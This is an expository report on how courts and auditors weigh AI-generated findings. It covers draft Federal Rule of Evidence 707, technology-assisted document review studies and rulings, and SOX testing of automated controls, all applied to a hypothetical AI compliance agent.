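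Even the developer of an agent built on a language model can't fully explain why it reached a particular answer. Under the draft Note, a judge should usually exclude output from a process nobody can explain, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney defend this approach in a 2025 law review article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpts in its papers. They borrow a comparison from computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has flown safely 100 times. Feigenson and Carney would accept the tested aircraft, but they had found no published tests of generative AI they thought good enough for court.

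Under proposed Rule 707, the 902(13) certificate would no longer be enough, though it may be all that the company needs today. The draft Note states that the certificate covers authenticity but doesn't assure reliability. It also states that output that satisfies Rule 707 automatically meets the accuracy requirement in Rule 901(b)(9), but that meeting this requirement isn't enough to satisfy Rule 707.

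Read literally, the redraft would make it oddly hard for the customer to use the company's own AI output against it. Suppose the agent concluded in May that access controls had failed, and managers accepted its report and did nothing. The hearsay rule wouldn't stop the customer from using the report against the company. But the redraft has no exemption for a party's own AI output, so the customer would have to prove, ordinarily with an expert, that an agent it has never seen is reliable. The company could object that the tool is unproven, even though it chose the agent and relied on it. The committee could fix this by adding a one-sentence exemption.

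### Arguments over the first draft

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Five witnesses testified at the first of two hearings, on January 15. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers as skeptical.

Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Department of Justice thinks the redraft is still too broad, because many technologies that prosecutors routinely use combine AI with other software. It would rather have no Rule 707. It predicted in a letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". At the May meeting, its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that litigants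 were not yet offering AI evidence without experts and that judges could already require an expert when they needed one. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem exists today, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues already see such evidence. She said that a tool that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but one that infers relationships from those contents is doing an expert's work. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* also endorses the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

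Shapiro's description fits compliance evidence fairly well for now, since none of the 19 recent opinions on Rule 901(b)(9) concerned a compliance report. But the lack of such opinions only weakly supports waiting, because a judge who hears no objection to an agent's conclusion will probably admit it without writing an opinion.

Another group feared the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm and policy centre, applauded the rule's goals but argued that the text would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Several commenters worried that it would give parties an official way to use AI without an expert, and some wanted courts to always require one. Others thought unbiased validation tests could show reliability without an expert, and that a requirement to use one would become outdated.

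Both sides have a point, and whether to require an expert should depend on the tool. If a tool answers the same narrow question thousands of times, a judge can probably learn more from a good error study than from an expert's explanation of the software. But if an agent has interpreted one company's access policy, someone has to explain why a study of other companies' policies applies to it. That is a reason to keep the redraft's general requirement of an expert for agents, at least until there are studies that closely match the cases in which parties use agents.

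Some commenters objected to building the rule on Rule 702 at all. One complained, in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for machines and algorithms. The translation is sometimes awkward, but a separate test would be worse because the same agent could pass or fail depending on whether an expert happened to present its conclusion, and lawyers would choose the easier route.

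A Florida business lawyer went further in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), arguing that the proposal rests on a flawed premise because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. But Rule 707 doesn't depend on AI output being testimony, because it only applies the requirements the law would impose if a person had reached the same conclusion.

### Treating AI output as a statement

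Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead fill the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of his article, which is forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review. Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No current rule squarely prevents this testimony, but if the officer repeated another person's conclusion, it would generally be inadmissible hearsay. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit AI statements that fit an existing hearsay exception.

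Under this approach, the agent's half-year conclusion would be hearsay even if no person had adopted it, and the company would probably invoke the business records exception. The nightly findings would fit that exception fairly well, since the agent makes them routinely and at the time. The July conclusion would have the same timing problem as the signed statement, and courts would have to decide whether an agent counts as "someone with knowledge".

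In the database case, Bellin's proposal has two advantages over the redraft. It would cover the simple finding about approved staff, which Rule 707 would probably not cover because making that finding takes no expertise. And if the existing exemption for an opponent's own statements applied, the customer could use the agent's May report against the company without first proving that the agent was reliable.

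The main weakness of the hearsay approach is that the business records exception depends on routine rather than accuracy. An agent that misread the access policy in the same way every night could still meet the routine requirement. Once the company shows that the agent made its findings regularly and on time, the customer has to show that they are untrustworthy. The redraft would make the company prove reliability from the start, which makes more sense because the company has much easier access to the agent's records and test results. The committee also regards hearsay as a poor fit because the usual remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. That objection is weaker, since courts admit plenty of business records whose authors never testify.

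Roth had proposed a broader approach in *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal. She argued that some machine output, like human testimony, is only as good as the credibility of its source. A machine may give false output because of its design, express its result unclearly or analyse the data badly. Roth wanted courts to test a machine's credibility in ways that suit machines, including disclosure and access before trial, impeachment, jury instructions and sometimes a requirement of corroborating evidence. She didn't think the hearsay rule was the right remedy. She also argued that a machine can be a "witness" against a criminal defendant under the Sixth Amendment, and that the defendant should then have a meaningful chance to impeach it.

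For the July attestation, this could mean letting the customer run the agent on databases with known faults, and showing the jury earlier findings that the company had to correct. Such tests would expose an unreliable agent much better than questioning the manager who signed. But they would be expensive, and vendors would resist them to protect trade secrets. A small customer might have the right to test the agent but not the money, so it would still be useful for a judge to screen the evidence first. Roth seems to agree. In May 2026 she told the committee that the revised versions addressed the public comments well, and that admitting AI analysis without Rule 702 scrutiny was untenable. The redraft's Note includes several safeguards of the kind she proposed, such as independent access to the system and impeachment with inconsistent results.

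### When a rule could take effect

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft and recommended no action on Rule 707 to its parent body, the Standing Committee, which met in June. Members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers, including on how to define AI and how litigants can prove its conclusions are reliable. They planned to do so at the next meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists for October 15 in Boston.

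The October agenda was also to include a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. If the customer claimed that the company had fabricated its log with generative AI, the customer would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The company would then have to persuade the judge that the log was more likely than not authentic. The draft wouldn't apply to the July statement merely because an AI agent wrote it, since the company isn't passing it off as something else. Deepfakes have rarely come up in federal courts so far, and only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported the day after the Boston meeting that OpenAI and Meta expect deepfakes to make courts' work harder.

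Bellin's abstract says the federal proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the 2025 text, but the committee kept the redraft under consideration in May. The redraft's prospects look poor. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. The committee usually attaches draft minutes to its report for the next Standing Committee meeting, so the official account of the October discussion should appear with the papers for the January 5, 2027 meeting.

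Even if the committee goes ahead, the process is slow. The committee approved a hearsay amendment in May 2025, after public comment. The amendment went to the Supreme Court that October and to Congress the following April, and it took effect on December 1, 2026. Furman told members in May 2026 that a deepfake rule published that summer could not take effect before December 1, 2028. The committee has agreed that the redraft of Rule 707 would need a new round of public comment. On the same timetable, a redraft published in the summer of 2027 could take effect on December 1, 2029 at the earliest. Bellin's change to the hearsay definition would have to go through the same process unless Congress enacted it.

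Ontario may move faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November 2026.

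## Measured accuracy and court approval of automated document review

No federal rule written for AI conclusions is in force yet, but US courts have supervised one kind of automated legal judgment for more than a decade. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side must search its own files and hand over the documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. If a customer sues the database company, this could involve a million emails, and courts now let software exclude most of them without a person reading them.

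Automated document review is the closest tested precedent for machine-generated attestations. A party runs software on its own records and has an interest in what turns up. A lawyer signs for the result, and the other side has to rely on work it mostly can't see. Researchers have also spent decades measuring how much such searches miss.

### How the review works

Lawyers call the method technology-assisted review, or TAR. A typical review has five steps:

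1. Lawyers read some of the documents and mark each one as relevant or not. These are the training examples.
2. A statistical classifier learns from the examples and ranks the remaining documents from most to least likely to be relevant.
3. Reviewers read down from the top of the ranking.
4. A stopping rule tells them when to quit, for instance when new batches contain hardly any relevant documents. They discard the rest unread.
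5. Someone reads a random sample of the discards to estimate how many relevant documents the review missed. This is the validation sample.

Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version that merges the early steps and can start from a single relevant document or a short query. It keeps updating the ranking based on reviewers' decisions until the reviewers have seen nearly every relevant document.

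The stopping rule is a weak point in these continuous reviews. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found that most such rules lack valid statistical guarantees. A random sample can provide one, but the sample must be larger when relevant documents are rarer. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the sample size needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to how common relevant documents are, so it doubles if they are half as common.

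Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it marks as relevant that actually are. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose the database company's review finds 36,400 relevant documents and discards 900,000. A lawyer then reads a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and finds 6 relevant ones.

- Elusion is 6/1,500, or 0.4%.
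- The review therefore missed about 0.4% of 900,000, or 3,600 documents.
- Recall is about 36,400/(36,400 + 3,600), or 91%.

Six relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, so the review could have missed between 1,300 and 7,800 relevant documents. Recall could be anywhere from 82% to 96%. These figures also assume that all 36,400 documents are relevant and that the lawyer read the sample correctly.

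A low elusion rate doesn't prove that recall is high. If the review had found only 3,600 relevant documents and the sample had given the same result, elusion would still be 0.4% but recall would be 50%. A lawyer who reports only the elusion rate hasn't given the other side enough information to judge recall.

### Early studies

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reviews evidence against the assumption, once common among lawyers, that no search could be better than a person reading every document. It starts with a 1985 study of keyword searching by David Blair and M.E. Maron. Skilled paralegals searched the files of a real legal matter for documents that answered 51 requests, and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Their average recall was 20%. Their precision was 79%, so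 most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may be why they thought they were doing well. The computer scientist Gerard Salton replied that they could have found more by broadening their searches and accepting lower precision.

Better data came from the Legal Track added in 2006 to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research exercise run by NIST. In 2009, the track gave teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and mock requests such as one for all documents about shredding or deleting evidence. Law students and professional reviewers marked a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could appeal any marking to a senior attorney, who made the final decision.

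Grossman and Cormack used these results to compare two of the teams with the human reviewers on five requests.

| Average over five requests | Software-assisted teams | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of the collection that people would read | 1.9% | 100% |

The difference in precision was far too large to be chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The human reviewers' recall ranged from about 25% on one request to 80% on another. Grossman and Cormack then examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes, such as overlooking an email whose writer expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., and 4% to be debatable.

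The study is good evidence that software *can* beat people, as its title claims, but weak evidence that it usually does. Eleven teams took part in the 2009 track, and Grossman and Cormack chose the two they thought most likely to show an advantage. Cormack had worked on one of them, the University of Waterloo's. The answer key is also questionable, because only the competing teams could appeal, and they had no reason to appeal a wrong marking they agreed with. The teams could also consult the senior attorney during the exercise, although the human reviewers had more detailed written guidance. Grossman and Cormack think the errors nobody appealed mostly made the human reviewers look more accurate than they were. That is plausible, but Grossman and Cormack also decided which misses were inarguable.

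A person had also read every document that the Waterloo team handed over, so the result supports using software to choose what people read rather than to make the final decision. TREC tested more automation in its 2015 and 2016 exercises. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that a fully automatic selection method scored 0.71 at the point where recall equals precision, while two teams that combined software with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51.

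These numbers all depend on who decides what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack describe an experiment in which teams of professionals reviewed documents that a company had already searched for a production to the Department of Justice. The same decisions by one team had a recall of 77% when a senior litigator settled the team's disagreements with a second team, but 49% when the company's original production served as the answer key.

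### Studies of generative AI

Generative AI needs no training examples. A lawyer writes instructions describing what counts as relevant, and a language model labels each document and explains the label. *Beyond the Bar* was the first study to try this in a live legal matter. It gave GPT-4 the kind of written protocol that human reviewers normally follow.

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested a commercial tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. Measured against human reviewers' decisions, the tool had 89% recall and 85% precision. Its results were less consistent when it sorted documents by legal issue.

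A larger study followed in June 2026. Robert Keeling's law firm, Redgrave LLP, ran the same tool on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation and compared it with an ordinary review, in which software ranked the documents and 24 people read them. The test was close to a compliance question because a document counted as relevant only if it held evidence of someone complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding federal requirements. An expert who hadn't seen either set of results reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

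| | Generative AI | Ranking software and human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

In *Results Are In*, a summary on the vendor's website, Keeling presents this as a faster workflow that also found more relevant documents. The saving in hours is hard to dispute, but the claim of higher recall is much shakier. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and objected that human reviewers could veto the older ranking software's choices, while nobody vetoed the AI's. Recall is 59.5% for the AI and 64% for the older software if reviewers can veto both, and 88% and 97% if they can veto neither. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because the older software had sent 34,409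 of the 45,004 documents to the reviewers.

Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two approaches are comparable, and that an older method, trained on 2,000 human decisions, does about as well as the AI. They developed that method, so they aren't neutral either, but they are right about the veto. The study still shows that generative AI can roughly match an established process with far less human work.

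The most useful finding for compliance is that the human team's quality check missed the team's own review mistakes. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a critique of the study, the team sampled its discards in the standard way and estimated recall at 100%, but the random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The software had ranked nearly all the relevant documents highly enough for people to read them, but the reviewers then wrongly rejected about a third. Each rejected document went back into the software as a training example, where the standard check couldn't detect the mistake.

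The expert was fallible too. Keeling's team showed him the AI's reasons for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had not. He changed ten of them to relevant and, according to Cameron, another six to borderline. Keeling takes this as a sign that the AI can help experts catch their mistakes. Cameron replies that nobody checked whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, and that nobody showed him arguments against documents he had marked relevant.

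### What judges approved

The first US ruling to approve TAR was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a discrimination case in New York involving about three million documents. Grossman and Cormack record in *Selected Court Citations* that Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck cited the 2011 study in stating that a review should aim for higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. The parties had broadly accepted the use of software and were disputing the details. The defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs its non-privileged training documents.

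Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck called it "now black letter law" that courts will let a party use TAR if it wants to. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) that he also found courts split on how much a party must disclose about the process. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), an employee suing the city wanted it to use TAR instead of keyword searches. Peck thought TAR would probably work better, but he refused to impose it because the party that holds the documents gets to choose a reasonable method.

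In England, the High Court approved the use of technology-assisted review (TAR) in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), where both sides had agreed to it and there were more than three million documents. The judge, Master Matthews, saw no evidence that the software would be less accurate than people and thought reading everything by hand would cost too much.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn used aiR, a generative AI tool, to make the final decisions on 204,444 documents while people checked samples from each category. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), which Peck co-wrote after leaving the bench, calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. That somewhat overstates the decision, because the plaintiffs never challenged the AI's role and Judge Laurel Beeler didn't have to rule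 on it.

The plaintiffs asked for the tool's elusion estimates and error rates, but Beeler refused because the parties' agreement on electronic documents required them only to disclose their use of TAR, and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific defect in what LinkedIn produced. As ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out, only the party doing the search has the data needed to calculate elusion. The other side must therefore find a gap in the production by some other means before it can ask for an estimate of how much was missed.

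Other judges have been more willing to examine how documents were reviewed. Two days after Beeler signed her order, a judge in the same district ruled on a dispute between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Uber, whose reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents relevant. Uber blamed broad search terms, and the FTC suspected that the reviewers were too strict. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the judge ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant, so that the FTC could check those decisions. He declined to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, mainly because the deadline was 11 days away.

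A week later in Washington, Judge John Bates allowed TAR only under a protocol that both sides had agreed in advance, and he required validation. Without it, he wrote, discovery "would be a black box", according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026). A California court had ruled similarly in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025) that the protocol there should "meaningfully address validation procedures", according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*.

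England's position on generative AI is more cautious. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (2025), the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor banned AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal considered AI generally appropriate for assisting human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex.

The most detailed terms so far come from an agreement between litigants. In *James v. Cerebras Systems* (2026), a California judge entered a protocol that the parties had negotiated, which eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) summarises. A party using AI must disclose:

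- the model, its version and where it runs;
- every prompt, and any change to a prompt within three business days;
- which types of document the AI doesn't examine, and how the party reviews those instead;
- the results of a validation sample of the discards, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points.

The parties expect elusion of no more than 3%. The human team in the Redgrave study would have met that limit even though it missed more than a third of the relevant documents. The published percentages imply that 26 of the 880 documents the team discarded in the expert's sample were relevant, an elusion rate of just under 3%. In the database company's review, 3% elusion would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of 57%. A protocol that limits elusion should therefore also set a minimum for recall.

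*You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (Minerva26, 2026) contrasts *Cerebras* with *Schulte* and describes two judges with opposite instincts about whether generative AI is just another form of technology-assisted review (TAR). The difference has more to do with the parties than the judges, because the *Cerebras* litigants had agreed to the disclosures and LinkedIn, in *Schulte*, had not. Minerva26's advice to negotiate for error rates at the start is sound, and it applies to compliance too. A customer who wants to know how often the database company's agent is wrong should have the contract require that disclosure before anything is stolen.

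### The lawyer's signature

Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each discovery response. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome for the case. If the certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction.

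The lawyer doesn't certify that the search found everything. A separate part of the rule requires the signer to certify that certain disclosures are "complete and correct", but those disclosures are the basic information that each side must volunteer, such as the names of its witnesses. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* tried to apply that standard to the search for documents. Peck rejected the argument and added that no lawyer in a case with so much data could honestly certify completeness, whatever the search method.

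Generative AI changes what a reasonable inquiry involves. ComplexDiscovery argues that if nobody reads most of the documents, the inquiry consists of writing the prompts, sampling the results and keeping records of validation, and that a lawyer who can't explain those choices will have trouble defending the signature Rule 26(g) requires. Judge Bates went further, rejecting the argument that validation was unnecessary because the rule doesn't specifically require it.

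### What carries over to compliance

Sampling carries over most easily. Suppose the database company's agent approved 20,000 requests for access between January and June. The company draws 300 of them at random, and someone who hasn't seen the agent's answers finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 200 wrong approvals. That is a much more informative statement than "our agent is accurate", and it costs a few days' work. (Auditors have sampling methods of their own.)

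The sample has to come from the right population, though. In *Schulte*, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow the collection before the AI reviewed it, and the plaintiffs objected that this would remove relevant documents. Beeler allowed it because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the strings were too narrow. But any recall figure calculated after such a filter excludes any relevant documents the filter removed. Similarly, a sample of the agent's approvals would provide no information about a database the agent never checked.

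The disclosure terms listed in *Cerebras* would also work almost unchanged for a compliance agent. Court rules can require disclosure even without such terms. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her to review were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. An auditor who lets an agent choose which access decisions to examine could face the same problem.

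A human signature is useful in both settings, but the lawyer's signature certifies that the effort was reasonable. A manager who signs "both controls worked from January to June" is asserting a fact, which can be false even after a careful inquiry. Like the lawyer, the company could certify only that it had made a reasonable inquiry, and add that it found no failures. That would be more honest, but customers might find it less reassuring.

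Courts also accept errors in discovery that would often be unacceptable in compliance. Uber's recall target of 75% allowed it to miss a quarter of the relevant documents. Courts can accept this because an opponent can often prove a point from the documents it does get. If a compliance agent catches 75% of control failures, it will wrongly attest that the other quarter didn't happen.

Another reason the opponent matters is that it can challenge the results. The FTC doubted Uber's numbers, had lawyers to argue about them and could ask a judge to intervene. Litigants may also have copies of emails that the other side failed to produce. The customer reading the July statement usually has none of these advantages, and no reason to look for mistakes until something goes wrong.

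Judges approved a way of finding documents without holding that the software's conclusions were true. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that the method had to satisfy Rule 702, the reliability test for expert evidence. Peck disagreed because nobody was offering the software's output at trial. Each email would be admissible or not on its own merits, however the defendant had found it. He added that Rule 702 would apply if the defendant called an expert to present the results of the process as evidence. If the database company cites his decision to get its agent's half-year conclusion admitted, the customer can cite that passage in response.

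## Automated control testing in financial reporting and auditing

The managers of a US public company must state every year whether its financial controls work, while a lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies only a reasonable inquiry. Software carries out many of those controls, and auditors have spent decades deciding how much testing an automated control needs. Their rules are the most developed guide to how much a machine's finding proves, but they were written for fixed rule checks rather than AI agents.

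### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. Under section 404(a), management assesses the company's internal control over financial reporting each year and publishes its conclusion. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor examines the same controls and reports on them, though many smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from this part. (Sections 302 and 906 separately make senior officers certify the company's reports in person.)

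The law covers only controls that affect the accounts, such as a control over who can change the accounting system. It would not normally cover encryption of a customer database.

Auditors doing 404(b) work follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. They have to judge the controls against the same recognised framework management uses, usually that of COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. They look for material weaknesses, which are flaws, or groups of flaws, that leave a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. A company with any material weakness can't call its controls effective, even if its accounts are correct.

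The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single date, normally the end of the financial year. The auditor must see the controls work for long enough before that date to support the opinion, which can be less than the full year. To also rely on a control to reduce other work on the accounts, the auditor needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. The database company's July statement that two controls worked from January to June therefore covers a longer period than a section 404 opinion.

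### Evidence an auditor needs before relying on a control

Suppose the database company is publicly traded and pays 40,000 supplier invoices a year. It pays an invoice only if the amount agrees, within 2%, with the purchase order and the record of goods received. Accountants call this a three-way match. Either a clerk or the accounting software can do it.

The auditor first tests the design, asking whether the control would prevent a material error if everyone followed it. A 2% tolerance is harmless on a $500 invoice but lets through an overcharge of $200,000 on a $10 million one. The auditor then tests whether the control operates as designed. The PCAOB ranks the available methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

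1. asking the staff about the control;
2. watching them perform it;
3. inspecting the documents it leaves behind;
4. performing it again independently.

An auditor cannot establish that a control works only by asking about it. Error-free accounts also don't prove that an automated invoice match works, since suppliers may have sent correct invoices that year. The auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls, and needs less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works.

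Auditors may use tests by the company's own staff, to an extent that depends on how competent and objective they are. The standard describes objectivity as the ability to work "impartially and with intellectual honesty", which makes sense for an internal auditor but not for an AI agent. For an agent, auditors would sensibly look at who can change its settings and validate its results separately. If the finance director can edit the agent's instructions, an auditor should treat its findings much like the finance director's own.

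### What a clean sample proves

When staff perform 40,000 matches by hand, auditors test a sample rather than re-perform them all. AS 2201 sets no sample size, but audit firms commonly test 25 or more instances of a control that staff perform many times a day.

Suppose an auditor draws *n* invoices at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, so it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

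| Invoices tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures among 40,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 4,500 |
| 59 | just under 5% | about 2,000 |
| 299 | just under 1% | about 400 |

One failure in a sample of 59 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5% to about 7.8%. An auditor who finds one failure needs a sample of 93 to bring the bound back to 5%.

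A sample of 25 with no failures is weak evidence by itself. Auditors can accept it because they also examine the accounts directly, other controls may catch the same errors, and the standard doesn't require a control to work every time. A customer reading an attestation about encryption may have no such backup.

The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor picked the invoices at random from a complete list and judged each one correctly.

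### Why an automated control needs fewer tests

If the accounting software does the three-way match, two tests may be enough. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, describes how to test the match in SAP, a widely used accounting and business system. The tester first checks that the tolerance settings are appropriate, then simulates the process with one case that should pass and one that should fail, and tries to trigger the tolerance.

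Two cases can be more informative than 25 random invoices because the software applies the same rule to every invoice. The 25 might all fall within the tolerance, and then the auditor would never see the software reject one.

In later years the auditor may not need to repeat even those two tests. AS 2201 allows "benchmarking" of fully automated controls, on the grounds that they don't generally break down through human failure. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In the following year, the auditor can conclude that it still works after confirming that it hasn't changed, as long as three kinds of general IT control are effective and the auditor keeps testing them:

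- Controls over program changes stop a programmer from altering the match without approval.
- Controls over access to programs stop an employee from widening the tolerance to 50% for a friend's invoice.
- Controls over computer operations catch problems such as an overnight job that fails to run.

The auditor can use a reliable report of when the company last compiled each program to check for changes. But a control can fail even if its code hasn't changed. The PCAOB gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. It also describes a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts, which stops working once staff begin to post credits. The auditor therefore has to set a new baseline from time to time. Benchmarking suits purchased software best when the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code.

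Benchmarked automated controls depend on the general IT controls. Suppose an auditor benchmarks 60 automated controls in an accounting system, and the database company's agent wrongly reports that only approved staff can change that system. The mistake weakens the evidence for all 60. Auditors should therefore demand much stronger validation of an agent that tests general IT controls than of one that tests a single invoice rule.

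### When the automated control is an AI model

If the company replaces the matching rule with a language model, the model can read invoices and delivery notes in any format and decide whether they describe the same goods. But a model that is wrong 3% of the time would still pass the two-case test about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94), so the test is almost worthless for the model even though it was nearly conclusive for the fixed rule.

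Some AI systems can be set up to always give the same answer to identical input. This helps an auditor repeat a test, but it doesn't justify testing only two invoices. The next invoice will have different wording, and the system may get it wrong even if it handled the first two correctly.

The requirement that the control hasn't changed is also harder to meet. A vendor may update the model, an employee may edit its instructions, or the company may add documents for it to consult. A report of compilation dates for the company's own programs might show none of these changes.

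The auditor therefore has to sample the model's decisions, much as for a manual control. A random sample is valid even if the model repeats the same mistake hundreds of times, because the randomness comes from the auditor's selection. But the sample only supports conclusions about the decisions it was drawn from. Suppose the auditor tests 59 invoices spread evenly over the year and finds no errors, but the vendor replaced the model in mid-November. Only about seven of those invoices were processed by the version in use at year-end, the date that matters for the opinion. With no errors in seven invoices, the upper bound on that version's error rate is about 35% at 95% confidence.

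AS 2201 already contains most of the reasoning for this result. It describes automated controls as generally lower risk, but only if the general IT controls are effective, and it lists a control's complexity and the judgment involved in operating it as risk factors. Its tests for benchmarking include whether the application is stable and whether the control corresponds to a defined program. A model that its vendor keeps updating would fail these tests. A company that keeps the same model version and instructions all year has a better argument, but it would still need a large baseline sample and a new one whenever its suppliers began sending unfamiliar documents.

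### Testing every transaction

Software can perform a control 40,000 times, and it can test one just as often. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper, describes an early system that did this kind of testing. They built it at AT&T Bell Laboratories for the company's internal auditors, who had to examine large billing systems with few paper records to inspect.

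The system extracted figures from the billing software's existing reports, such as the number of bills due to go out and the number held back for errors. It compared these figures with standards the auditors had set and raised an alarm when one fell outside its limits. Minor alarms concerned the audit system itself or went to operating managers, and more serious ones went to auditors and top management. People still had to investigate the alarms and decide what they meant.

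A later pilot at Siemens, the German engineering group, examined control settings instead of billing figures. Michael Alles, Gerard Brennan, Alexander Kogan and Vasarhelyi reported on it in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2006). Their system had read-only access to the settings in Siemens's business software. They found that people had greatly underestimated how much of an auditor's work could be written down as formal rules. They also found that preventing "alarm floods" was critical, so they ranked the alarms and sent each kind to the appropriate person.

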